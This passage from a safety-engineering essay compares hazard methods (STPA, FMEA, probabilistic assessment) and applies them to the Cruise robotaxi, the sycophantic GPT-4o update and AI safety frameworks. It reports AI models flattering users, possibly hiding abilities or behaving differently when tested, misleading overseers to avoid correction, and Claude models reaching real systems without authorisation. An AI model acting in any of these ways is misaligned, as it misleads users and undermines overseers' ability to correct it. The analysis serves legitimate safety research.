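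This system has no automatic control. People start the pump and open most of the valves by hand, so the analysis had little chance of finding the software flaws and conflicts between controllers that STPA is meant to reveal. Nuclear experts who discussed the work with Koivisto found the control diagram most useful, because it combined information from many documents in one picture.

### Comparisons with FMEA

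*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) points out that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods like FMEA came from people who had created or helped develop STPA. In one of these, Fleming and colleagues applied STPA to a new air traffic procedure and found 19 safety requirements missing from the official analyses.

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA with FMEA on a system that brakes a car automatically when a collision threatens. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, with long experience in industry, then carried out an FMEA without looking at the earlier results. The two analyses took about the same amount of time.

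STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA produced 21. Eleven of STPA's hazards matched 13 of FMEA's, because two of STPA's were broader. Another 11 came only from STPA and 8 only from FMEA, for a total of 30 distinct hazards. The methods found software hazards about equally well, but STPA gave more detailed causes. Two of the hazards that only STPA found involved interactions between components, while none of those that only FMEA found did.

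These results count against the claim that STPA finds everything FMEA does and more. But only one analyst applied each method, so the differences may come from the analysts rather than the methods. The STPA analyst also made the first decision about which hazards matched.

A classroom experiment avoids the problem of relying on one person. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart used STPA, FMEA or fault trees to identify safety requirements for software. STPA was the most effective and fault trees the least. The studies disagree about speed. STPA was much faster than HAZOP at the fertiliser plant, about as fast as FMEA on the car, and slower than both FMEA and fault trees in the classroom. The students had only just learned the methods, and Leveson reports that STPA takes less effort with experience.

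### Different analysts, different results

STPA depends on many judgements, such as where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as a controller. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to AI coding agents inside the companies that develop them. They accept that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly arrive at a different control structure and different hazards.

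A regulator needs to know how much the results depend on who did the work. NRC staff told Thomas that they had no criteria for judging whether an STPA team was competent. Koivisto found that the number of scenarios depended heavily on how much the analyst combined similar causes, so a count of scenarios is a poor measure of quality.

Carlucci and colleagues reply that all qualitative safety methods involve judgement, and that these methods make the judgements visible so others can check them. For instance, a reviewer can see that a control diagram omits the maintenance crew and ask why.

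Working in teams also helps. In the NRC trial, groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results. Simple probability may explain this. If each analyst has a 50% chance of noticing a hazard, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four analysts working independently will notice it. The gain is smaller if the analysts think alike, and there is none if the hazard depends on a fact that nobody on the team knows.

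Researchers could measure the variation by giving one system to several independent teams and counting how many of the same hazards the teams find. The NRC groups came close to this, but Thomas does not give figures for the overlap.

### Hazards that nobody has found

A team that finishes an STPA cannot tell how many hazards it has missed. Its list of scenarios is incomplete, though the four categories of unsafe control action may be complete. Comparing methods does not solve this, because nobody has a full list of hazards to check them against. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021) compares analyses of an autonomous ship design by two independent teams. Without a full list, it could assess only how complete each analysis was relative to the other.

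The overlap between two analyses allows a rough estimate. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They tag and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch has tags.

In the study of the car's braking system, FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards that STPA found. It found 19 in total, once the broader ones are merged. If those 19 are also half of all the hazards that exist, there would be about 38. The two methods together found 30, so about 8 would be hazards that neither found.

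The estimate assumes that the analyses were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are much more obvious than others, and the obvious ones increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out hazards that neither method could reveal. It is still useful as a warning, because if two competent teams find few of the same hazards, both have probably missed many.

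### The lack of probabilities

STPA gives no probabilities and does not rank its scenarios. This matters most at an existing plant, where Koivisto notes that the owners probably cannot deal with every scenario. Finland's nuclear regulator also requires a probabilistic risk assessment for every power reactor, and Koivisto found that fitting STPA into such an assessment would need more research.

Leveson replies that estimates of rare events are often badly wrong, as they were for the Boeing 787's batteries. The risk from wrong requirements is especially hard to estimate, because software does the same unsafe thing every time the relevant circumstances arise.

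Engineers may still be able to estimate how often those circumstances arise. In Kletz's reactor, for example, the computer held the cooling-water flow constant after any fault signal. If the plant runs one batch a day and this rule is dangerous for the first 30 minutes of each, it is dangerous 1/48 of the time. With four fault signals a year at random moments, a dangerous coincidence would occur about once in 12 years. Engineers would use STPA to identify the scenario and get the numbers from plant records.

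The method that EPRI and Sandia developed adds STPA's unsafe control actions to a fault tree. Williams and Clark tried it on a small laboratory rig that circulates water through a cooling tank. The ordinary fault tree for the tank running dry had 7 basic events, and the combined one had 30. It gave 176 combinations that could empty the tank:

| What the combination contains | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
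| Only hardware failures | 12 | 7% |
| Hardware failures and unsafe digital commands | 68 | 39% |
| Only unsafe digital commands | 96 | 55% |

The ordinary tree could reveal only the combinations in the first row. But to sort the combinations, Williams and Clark gave every unsafe command a probability of one, so the result shows what could happen but not how likely it is.

Koivisto suggests ranking scenarios crudely with the risk priority numbers used in FMEA. Analysts score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiply the three. Sulaman and colleagues warn that the resulting ranking can be misleading. In their analysis, an attacker impersonating one of the car's sensors had the maximum severity but scored 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, below a failed warning display at 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

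For some risks, probabilities may not be available. Carlucci and colleagues considered estimating the chance that a company loses control of its AI agents, but found no established way to divide such an event into steps and no past catastrophe from which to calculate a rate. NRC staff regarded STPA and probabilistic assessment as complementary, which seems right where engineers have reliable failure data for only some parts of a system.

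### Could an accident count against STAMP?

Critics can also argue that STAMP is unfalsifiable, because almost any accident can be blamed on an unenforced constraint. If investigators would find "inadequate control" whether or not STAMP were a good theory, finding it is not evidence for it.

A good fit to one past case may show that STAMP is practical, but it cannot show that the model is valid. Some of STAMP's supporters overlook this. The paper *STAMP*, for example, applies the model to a case from the oil and gas industry and presents the exercise as a demonstration of the model's validity. Older accident models are similarly hard to validate against past cases, because an investigator can describe almost any mistake as a human failure.

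The best answer is to test STPA's predictions. A completed STPA lists the ways a loss could happen, so if the loss happens in some other way, the analysis missed it. The fertiliser study and the NRC trial both tested STPA this way, using analysts who wrote their lists without knowing what had gone wrong.

Such a test is strict only if the judges decide beforehand what counts as a match. "The operator has a wrong process model" would match a large share of accidents, whereas "the seal gas valve stays open after the methanator trips" would match very few. The judges should also count false alarms, preferably by including some systems that have run safely for years. Otherwise a team could succeed by listing everything it can think of.

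### Perrow's normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in the 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one event follows another so fast, and with so little slack, that people cannot step in. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, and a dam is the reverse. Perrow considered nuclear power plants both extremely complex and extremely tightly coupled.

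Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. A lamp in the control room went out when the system commanded the valve to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They also misread other signs and reduced the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. Each fault was small, but the operators had not been trained to recognise the combination.

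Perrow argues that adding safeguards can make matters worse, because each one brings new interactions. Adding one device to a system of 20 parts creates 20 new pairs of parts that could interact. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Perrow also argued that complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict central control, and that an organisation cannot fully have both.

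Perrow called accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. His theory therefore gives no accident rate, and it has no scale for complexity or coupling, so it is hard to test. Air travel is evidence against a strong version of the theory. Airliners are complex and tightly coupled, yet fatal accidents per flight have fallen enormously since the 1970s, while aircraft have become more automated.

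### Downer's epistemic accidents

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how engineers establish that technologies are safe, identifies a different limit. Engineers can never test a design under every condition it will meet, so they must rely on assumptions about which tests are realistic. Some of these assumptions will be wrong even if they are well founded. In his 2011 paper *737-Cabriolet*, Downer calls the resulting losses epistemic accidents because they come from gaps in knowledge.

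The paper's main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, about 5.5 metres of the roof tore off a Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Boeing's engineers had expected any crack in the aircraft's skin to turn when it reached a reinforcing strip, opening a small flap that would release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets joined together. Boeing had tested the fuselage, but it used a new section that had not spent years in salty air.

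Downer's example is open to dispute, because an accident is epistemic only if nobody had a good reason beforehand to doubt the assumption that failed. The NTSB blamed the airline's maintenance programme for not detecting the damage, and Boeing had already warned airlines that glued joints on early 737s could separate. Moerdijk is open to the same objection, because incidents at other Shell sites had already contradicted the 1977 test.

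Leveson does not claim that analysis can find everything. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, writes of never having met an engineer who believed that people could foresee and prevent every accident. The disagreement with Perrow and Downer is about how much must remain and why, and it leads to different expectations:

| Question | Leveson | Perrow | Downer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will these accidents be most common? | Where controls enforce safety constraints poorly | In complex, tightly coupled systems, even well-run ones | In new designs with little service experience |
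| What could a thorough analysis have found? | Most of the causes | Many single faults, but not every combination | Nothing that contradicts what experts had good reason to believe |
| What does an extra safeguard do? | It helps if it does not undermine another control | Beyond some point, it adds more danger than it removes | It helps only against dangers that engineers understand |
| Will the same accident happen again? | Yes, if the weak controls remain | Probably not, because the combination was a coincidence | Yes, in similar systems, until engineers correct the assumption |

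The safety record of airliners fits Downer's view better than Perrow's, because manufacturers change their designs slowly and learn from millions of flights. It also fits Leveson's view, because aviation has strong controls, from pilot training to accident investigation. A better test would compare new and old designs that had been analysed equally carefully. If the new ones still had more accidents of this kind, that would favour Downer.

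Researchers could also choose past accidents at random and give STPA teams only the records from before each one. If better teams found nearly all the causes, that would support Leveson. If even the best teams kept missing the same accidents, that would support Perrow if the misses came from unexpected combinations of known faults, or Downer if they came from mistaken but reasonable beliefs. The existing blind trials cannot decide between these views, because they used a few systems with flaws that the organisers already knew about and older methods had missed.

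## AI systems that did harm while their measurements looked acceptable

Several of the mechanisms behind accidents in plants and aircraft have also appeared in AI systems. There are detailed public accounts of two cases, a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. Developers of advanced AI also use their own limits, called capability thresholds. A few researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI systems.

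### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the next lane, where a driverless taxi ran over her. The taxi stopped, then moved forward about 6 metres with her trapped underneath. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that owned the taxi, hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and published the findings in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

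| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, when the taxi is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's computer commands it to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | The taxi starts to pull over |
| 5.8 s | A check on the wheels orders a stop |
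| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

In the first impact, the pedestrian entered the taxi's path late, and when the taxi detected something in the road ahead and braked, it could only reduce the force of the collision. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her completely only by braking at the moment she landed, about half a second earlier than it did. The software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would cross the taxi's path, not whether they would hit each other.

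The second movement had a different cause. The impact set off the collision detector, as intended. The software then had to choose between an emergency stop and pulling over out of traffic, based partly on which side of the car had been hit. It inferred the side from the positions of objects tracked just before the impact. The pedestrian was so low and close that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over.

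The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre was supposed to end. But its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Yet Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems as defective (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). As with the Mars lander, whether the software failed depends on the standard used. The software followed its rules for a side impact, but Cruise did not want a car to pull over after hitting a person lying in front of it.

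In systems-theoretic terms, the software had a wrong process model and gave a command that would have been reasonable in another context. The manoeuvre aims for what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the term means only a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash; other choices may be safer.

The taxi's speed did not indicate the danger. It never exceeded 31 km/h on a street with a 40 km/h limit, and it was at most 12 km/h while the taxi dragged the pedestrian. But the collision detector did cross its threshold in time, so the dragging is mainly an example of a wrong response to a timely detection. A later threshold crossing limited the harm. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, which made one wheel turn differently from the others, and a system designed to detect malfunctions stopped the car.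 Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres.

A safety constraint for this situation might be that a car that has hit a person must not move until somebody has established where that person is. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission to move from the company's remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over.

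Such a rule could leave cars blocking traffic and emergency vehicles, a problem that had already caused tension between Cruise and the city. Cruise instead updated the collision software so that the car would have stayed still in this accident.

The officials who supervised Cruise also did not get full information. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. According to the law firm that reviewed Cruise's conduct, staff tried to show a full video in these briefings but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three of them. The firm did not find that staff intended to mislead anyone. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

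The comparison with a plant has limits. A thermometer measures a definite physical quantity, but a car's software has to infer from cameras and lasers whether a person is under the car, on streets that anyone can enter. Plant designers can also often choose a safe state in advance, such as having the steam off, whereas a car's safest response depends on its surroundings. Standing still protects someone underneath but would be dangerous on a railway crossing. This difference is one of degree, because closing the gas outlet at Moerdijk was also safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

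### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this.

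OpenAI had tested the update before release. Offline evaluations, which put a fixed set of questions to a model, generally looked good. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response.

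OpenAI could see by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The closest parallel is the reactor whose thermometer gave the same reading whether 10% or 40% of the material was unreacted. OpenAI's tests measured useful quantities, but not the one that mattered here.

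User approval was also a misleading measure of usefulness. In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means an answer was bad, but people may give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so approval can rise as a model becomes more sycophantic. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so it was a poor check on a model trained to earn them.

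The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simplified formula shows how this can happen:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Here w is the weight given to approval. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering answer wins whenever w is more than one third. Suppose also that w starts at 0 and that two changes each add 0.2 to it. With only one of the changes, the honest answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. With both, w is 0.4 and the flattering answer wins, by 0.72 to 0.68.

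OpenAI tested the combined model before release, so testing the changes separately was only part of the problem. Testing the combination helps only if the tests measure the quantity that changed.

This account comes from the company itself and gives no figures for the size of the effect. It describes risks to users' mental health and behaviour but reports no injuries to particular people, so it is better evidence of a hazard than of a loss.

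The case differs from a plant accident in other ways too. Offline evaluations run before release, so they resemble an acceptance test more than a gauge on a running plant. Chemists can find the temperature at which a mixture decomposes, but there is no known level at which agreeing with users becomes dangerous, and agreeing is often correct. OpenAI could also restore the old model within a day, whereas nobody can reverse an explosion. Restoring the model did not undo the effects of any bad advice that people had already followed.

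The testers were uneasy, but nobody had agreed how to respond to that kind of warning. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases. It has also committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and user tests look good.

### Capability thresholds as limits

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and California law now requires them to. These frameworks commonly set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company considers stronger safeguards necessary. The company tests its models for that ability and compares the results with the threshold, much as an operator compares a temperature with a limit.

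Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for two abilities, "automation of AI R&D" (research and development) and "development of novel biological and chemical weapons". The concern about the first is that AI could greatly speed up the development of more powerful AI.

The containment condition applies here too. Let S be the models that appear below every threshold, and R the models that the company's present safeguards can keep from causing a catastrophe. The thresholds give protection only if every model in S is also in R. Updating a threshold changes S but not R.

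Anthropic lists several limitations of its own assessment that could put a model in S but outside R:

- **Hidden abilities.** Models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes, so a test result may be too low.
- **Sudden change.** Abilities and tendencies may change abruptly as models grow. A model could then pass a threshold by a wide margin between one test and the next, which would be a late crossing.
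- **Awareness of tests.** Models may recognise more often than the company thinks that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

A thermometer has no counterpart to the last problem, because a liquid does not react to being measured by hiding its temperature.

Thresholds also cover only the dangers that somebody has listed. Anthropic's report analyses three: misaligned models (models with aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the report, notes that this list is not exhaustive. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a problem of behaviour, so checking the model against a limit on its ability to make weapons would not have revealed it.

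Even when a company has chosen the right ability, it may be hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

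METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential material had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the reasoning, although METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

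The misalignment part of Anthropic's report relies on a chain of arguments instead of a single threshold. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed it in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or cut the review but did neither.

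A finding of low risk is weak evidence if the same method would probably give that finding when the risk was high. In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being highly dangerous, and an assessment correctly clears 95% of safe models. If it also clears 5% of dangerous ones, a favourable result reduces the chance of danger to about 0.6%. If it clears 60% of dangerous ones, the chance falls only to about 6.6%. This difference shows why METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still doubt the methods behind it.

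Jurkovic and colleagues also identify an assumption that the risk is low because models cannot yet do much harm. This assumption becomes less reliable with each more capable model, even if the company's safeguards and procedures stay the same.

When a model crosses a capability threshold, the company has to decide what to do and somebody needs the authority to do it, whereas a trip shuts a valve automatically. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published frameworks name a role with authority to widen a model's deployment, but none with authority to narrow it. Companies may have assigned that authority internally without publishing it.

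### First uses of STPA on advanced AI

STPA starts from losses and control loops, so analysts can use it to look for dangers that no threshold covers. In 2025, Elif Ayvali and Simon Mylius separately published applications of it to AI. Later that year, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) listed causes that other analysts could use as prompts in their own analyses.

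Their basic case is a loop in which people control a system that contains an AI model. They go through each part of the loop and ask how features of advanced AI could make it ineffective:

| Part of the loop | How people could lose control |
|---|---|
| Rules for choosing actions | Staff know they should switch the AI off, but their organisation depends on it too much |
| Process model | Staff underestimate the AI's abilities and use safeguards designed for a weaker system |
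| Controlled process | The AI ranks its goals differently from what its designers intended, and ignores some commands |
| Actuators | A command arrives late, or not at all |
| Sensors | Feedback about the AI is missing, late or wrong |

Most of these causes have counterparts in the plant accidents. Staff who rely on safeguards made for a weaker system resemble the operators at Moerdijk, who relied on a test of an older catalyst. The main difference is that an AI, unlike a chemical reaction, may adapt its behaviour to deceive the people controlling it. Barrett and colleagues include cases in which an AI understands how people supervise it and gives them misleading feedback to avoid correction.

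The study covers one simple control structure, and only during operation. It leaves out groups of AI agents, models that improve themselves, and automated controllers that contain AI. Its worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to search chat messages for bomb threats. Barrett and colleagues found their list easy to apply to this example, but that does not show the list would prevent a loss. They also leave open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than people.

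An AI that acts on its surroundings can itself have a wrong process model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. They would have struggled to apply a rule against attacks outside the simulation, because they had been told that everything they could reach was inside it. This alone does not prove that a correct description would have stopped them.

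In their study of AI coding agents, Carlucci and colleagues list the hazard that a company's safeguards do not match the model's actual abilities. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the safeguards must always be strong enough for the model in use. A second constraint is that if they are not, the company must detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

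Researchers using STPA found that a correct command to stop an agent could come too late because a warning was slow to arrive or the company was slow to decide. Nothing has to break for this to happen. The command is unsafe only because of its timing, as with the valve commands in the batch reactor.

Their other main finding is that safeguards can gradually stop fitting the model without any single failure. They reached it with a different method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. Pressure to work faster, tiredness with false alarms and growing trust in the AI can lead a company to relax several safeguards at about the same time. Each decision may be sensible on its own, as in Rasmussen's account of drift.

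The combination matters because the safeguards' miss rates multiply. If three independent safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous changes to the company's software, one dangerous change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each miss rate triples to 30%, 27 in 1,000 get past.

The mismatch can also appear suddenly, when a company replaces a model with a more capable one. Unchanged safeguards that were adjusted to the old model may not suit the new one. In terms of the containment condition, R stays the same but the new model may lie outside it, even though the safeguards still pass the checks written for the old model.

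Carlucci and colleagues recommend that companies regularly report figures on how well their safeguards work in practice, with summaries for the public and full details for an auditor. One figure would compare how much code agents produce with how many people are available to review it.

There is little evidence yet that these findings describe what happens inside real companies. Carlucci and colleagues used only public documents and modelled a generic developer, so they analysed how companies describe their work rather than how staff do it. They used a language model to suggest scenarios, and they accept that other analysts could reach different results. They did not rank the hazards, because the necessary data were not public. FRAM analyses also start from the assumption that everyone involved is trying to do a good job, so they do not cover an AI that deliberately works around its safeguards.

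Neither study compared its predictions with later events. An AI company could make this comparison by completing an STPA before each release, keeping the list of scenarios unchanged, and checking it against later incidents. For the GPT-4o update, a specific enough entry would have been "the company releases a model that endorses harmful plans because users rate agreement highly".

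## Writing AI safety properties when limits are not enough

STPA produces rules in ordinary language, such as "the computer must not open the catalyst valve unless cooling water is flowing". Supporters of guaranteed safe AI want mathematical proof that an AI system will keep such rules. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues introduced the term in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone cannot give enough assurance when an AI system is as safety-critical as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. Testers may find and fix some dangerous behaviour but miss the rest.

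### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Suppose a chemical firm replaces the computer that controls the batch reactor's two valves with an AI system. To guarantee safety, its engineers need three things:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. Here it might be a set of equations for how fast the batch warms with each valve open or shut.
- **A safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
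- **A verifier** shows that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The AI proposes commands, and only those that pass the verifier reach the valves, so engineers don't need to understand how the AI arrived at them. The guarantee may be a proof that the AI never breaks the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded:

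| Level | Kind of specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A group of people judge the system's safety |
| 2 | Rules in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express |
| 4 | Formal rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI assembles from parts, all of which people have checked |
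| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express |
| 7 | A complete account of everything people might want, in every context |

Temperature limits and most interlocks belong to level 3. World models and verifiers have similar scales. The verifier scale runs from no quantitative guarantee to a proof short enough for people to read and check.

### What a proof establishes

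A history is a complete record of what happens in a plant over time. Let W be the histories that can really occur with the AI in control, M those that the world model allows, Φ those that the specification accepts, and N those without a loss. The plant is safe if

W ⊆ M ⊆ Φ ⊆ N

The verifier establishes only the middle step, that the specification accepts every history the model allows. Engineers have to justify the other two by experiment, experience and hazard analysis. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, calls the weaknesses in those two steps the model gap and the requirement gap.

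The first step also covers the sensors. The AI responds to readings, so the model has to include every way a reading can differ from the quantity it represents.

Engineers could have produced flawless proofs about most of the systems in earlier accidents, using the beliefs of the time, and the accidents would still have happened:

| Accident | Where the error would have been | The error |
|---|---|---|
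| Mars Polar Lander | Specification | It omitted the ban on using sensor data from above 40 metres |
| China Airlines 006 | Specification | It covered the bank angle but not how much control the autopilot had left |
| Überlingen | Model | Both crews obey TCAS |
| Moerdijk | Model | Ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst |
| Bhopal | Model, once true | The refrigeration is on |
| ICI reactor | Link to sensors | A running pump means that the glycerol is moving |
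| Texas City | Link to sensors | The level reading follows the height of the liquid |

But verification might have saved the Mars lander, because engineers had already seen the false signals from its legs in tests. If the model had included those signals and the specification had required the engines to run until the lander was on the ground, an exhaustive verifier would have found the fatal sequence that the experts missed. Formal verification is most useful when people know the individual facts but can't check every combination of them.

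Developers could let an AI learn the world model from data instead of writing it by hand. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* points out that someone must still check the learned model against reality. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that such models are good at prediction but usually leave out the assumptions, operating limits and causes that a safety argument needs. For example, a model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility without being able to show how much less safe a car becomes when its sensors deteriorate.

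### Five kinds of rule for one reactor

Engineers often write safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, found it in 13 of 38 studies of AI agents, more than any other formal basis. In the formulas below, □ means "at every moment", ◇≤20 means "at some moment within the next 20 seconds", and ⇒ means "implies". The numbers in the formulas are invented.

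The simplest rule is a limit on a variable. If the batch normally runs at 72 °C, the firm might require

□(temperature < 90 °C)

A temperature limit can be checked with just a thermometer, and it covers overheating from any cause. But if the AI adds catalyst without cooling, the thermometer would show a violation only after the catalyst is in the reactor.

A ban on an action in a context works earlier:

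□(open catalyst valve ⇒ water flow is full)

Thomas's formal version of STPA produces rules of this kind. They apply only at the moment of the command, so the AI has not broken this rule if the water fails a minute later.

That case needs a rule about timing:

□(catalyst valve open and water flow below full ⇒ ◇≤20 close catalyst valve)

At 1.8 °C a minute, a batch without cooling warms by only 0.6 °C in 20 seconds. The rule needs a deadline to be a safety property rather than a liveness property. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes safety properties as those under which something bad never happens, and liveness properties as those under which something good eventually happens. Without a deadline, no record of a batch could show that the AI had broken the rule, because the AI might still close the valve later.

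Order can matter too. The firm may want water to run at full flow for 30 seconds before any catalyst enters, to confirm that the pipe is clear:

□(open catalyst valve ⇒ ■≤30 water flow is full)

Here ■≤30 means "throughout the previous 30 seconds", so whatever checks the rule must keep a record of the flow.

So far the rules concern only the AI. But the operator can press Stop, and another controller on the site may divert the cooling water. A system-level property covers them all:

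□ ◇≤20 (heat removed ≥ heat given off)

The reaction must never outpace the cooling for more than 20 seconds, whichever of their allowed actions the operator and the other controllers take. The AI can't guarantee this alone, because closing the catalyst valve does not stop the catalyst already inside. Engineers who tried to prove the property would discover that they needed a second water supply or some other way to stop the reaction quickly.

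Finally, proofs of these rules rely on assumptions, such as that the condenser removes 300 kW at full flow. A run-time check compares the plant with the model while it operates:

□(temperature differs from prediction by more than 1 °C ⇒ ◇≤5 backup controller in charge)

If scale has reduced the condenser's capacity to 250 kW while the reaction gives off 300 kW, the batch warms by 0.3 °C a minute. The check detects this after just over three minutes, whereas the temperature would take an hour to reach 90 °C. A controller can compensate for such a decline by opening the water valve further, which would keep the check from detecting it, so the check should also cover the valve's position.

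This resembles the assumption-based leading indicators that Leveson proposes for organisations, but it works in minutes and only on what sensors can measure, so it would not detect an order for a different catalyst.

Each form of rule could have caught at least one earlier accident:

| Form | Accident | A rule that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Texas City | Stop the feed when the level reading reaches 72% |
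| Ban in a context | Mars Polar Lander | Do not stop the engines because of a touchdown recorded above 40 metres |
| Ban in a context | Cruise robotaxi | After hitting a person, do not move until somebody has established where they are |
| Order and timing | Kletz's reactor | Bring the cooling water to full flow within a set time of adding catalyst, whatever alarms sound |
| Order and timing | Swiss acrylic acid runaway | Never let the share of acid added run far ahead of the share of persulfate |
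| System-level | Überlingen | Whatever the air traffic controller and TCAS advise, the crews' responses keep the aircraft apart |
| Run-time check | Texas City | Raise an alarm if the level falls while more liquid enters than leaves |
| Run-time check | China Airlines 006 | Raise an alarm if the autopilot turns the wheel much further than level flight should need |

These rules are easy to write with hindsight, and a firm might not have followed them. Operators at Texas City routinely filled the tower past 72%, so managers might have bypassed a trip set at that level.

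Moerdijk is a harder test because engineers who believed that ethylbenzene was inert had no reason to ban warming it, and they would have left the gas out of a system-level proof. A run-time check for unexpected heat could have helped without new knowledge of the chemistry, because an inert liquid should not generate heat. But the reactor's few temperature sensors did not detect the hot spots, so even this check might have failed.

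### An assistant with no sensor for harm

Now suppose the AI is a general-purpose assistant that answers questions, writes programs and sends email for its users. Its developers want it never to cause harm, but no instrument measures harm.

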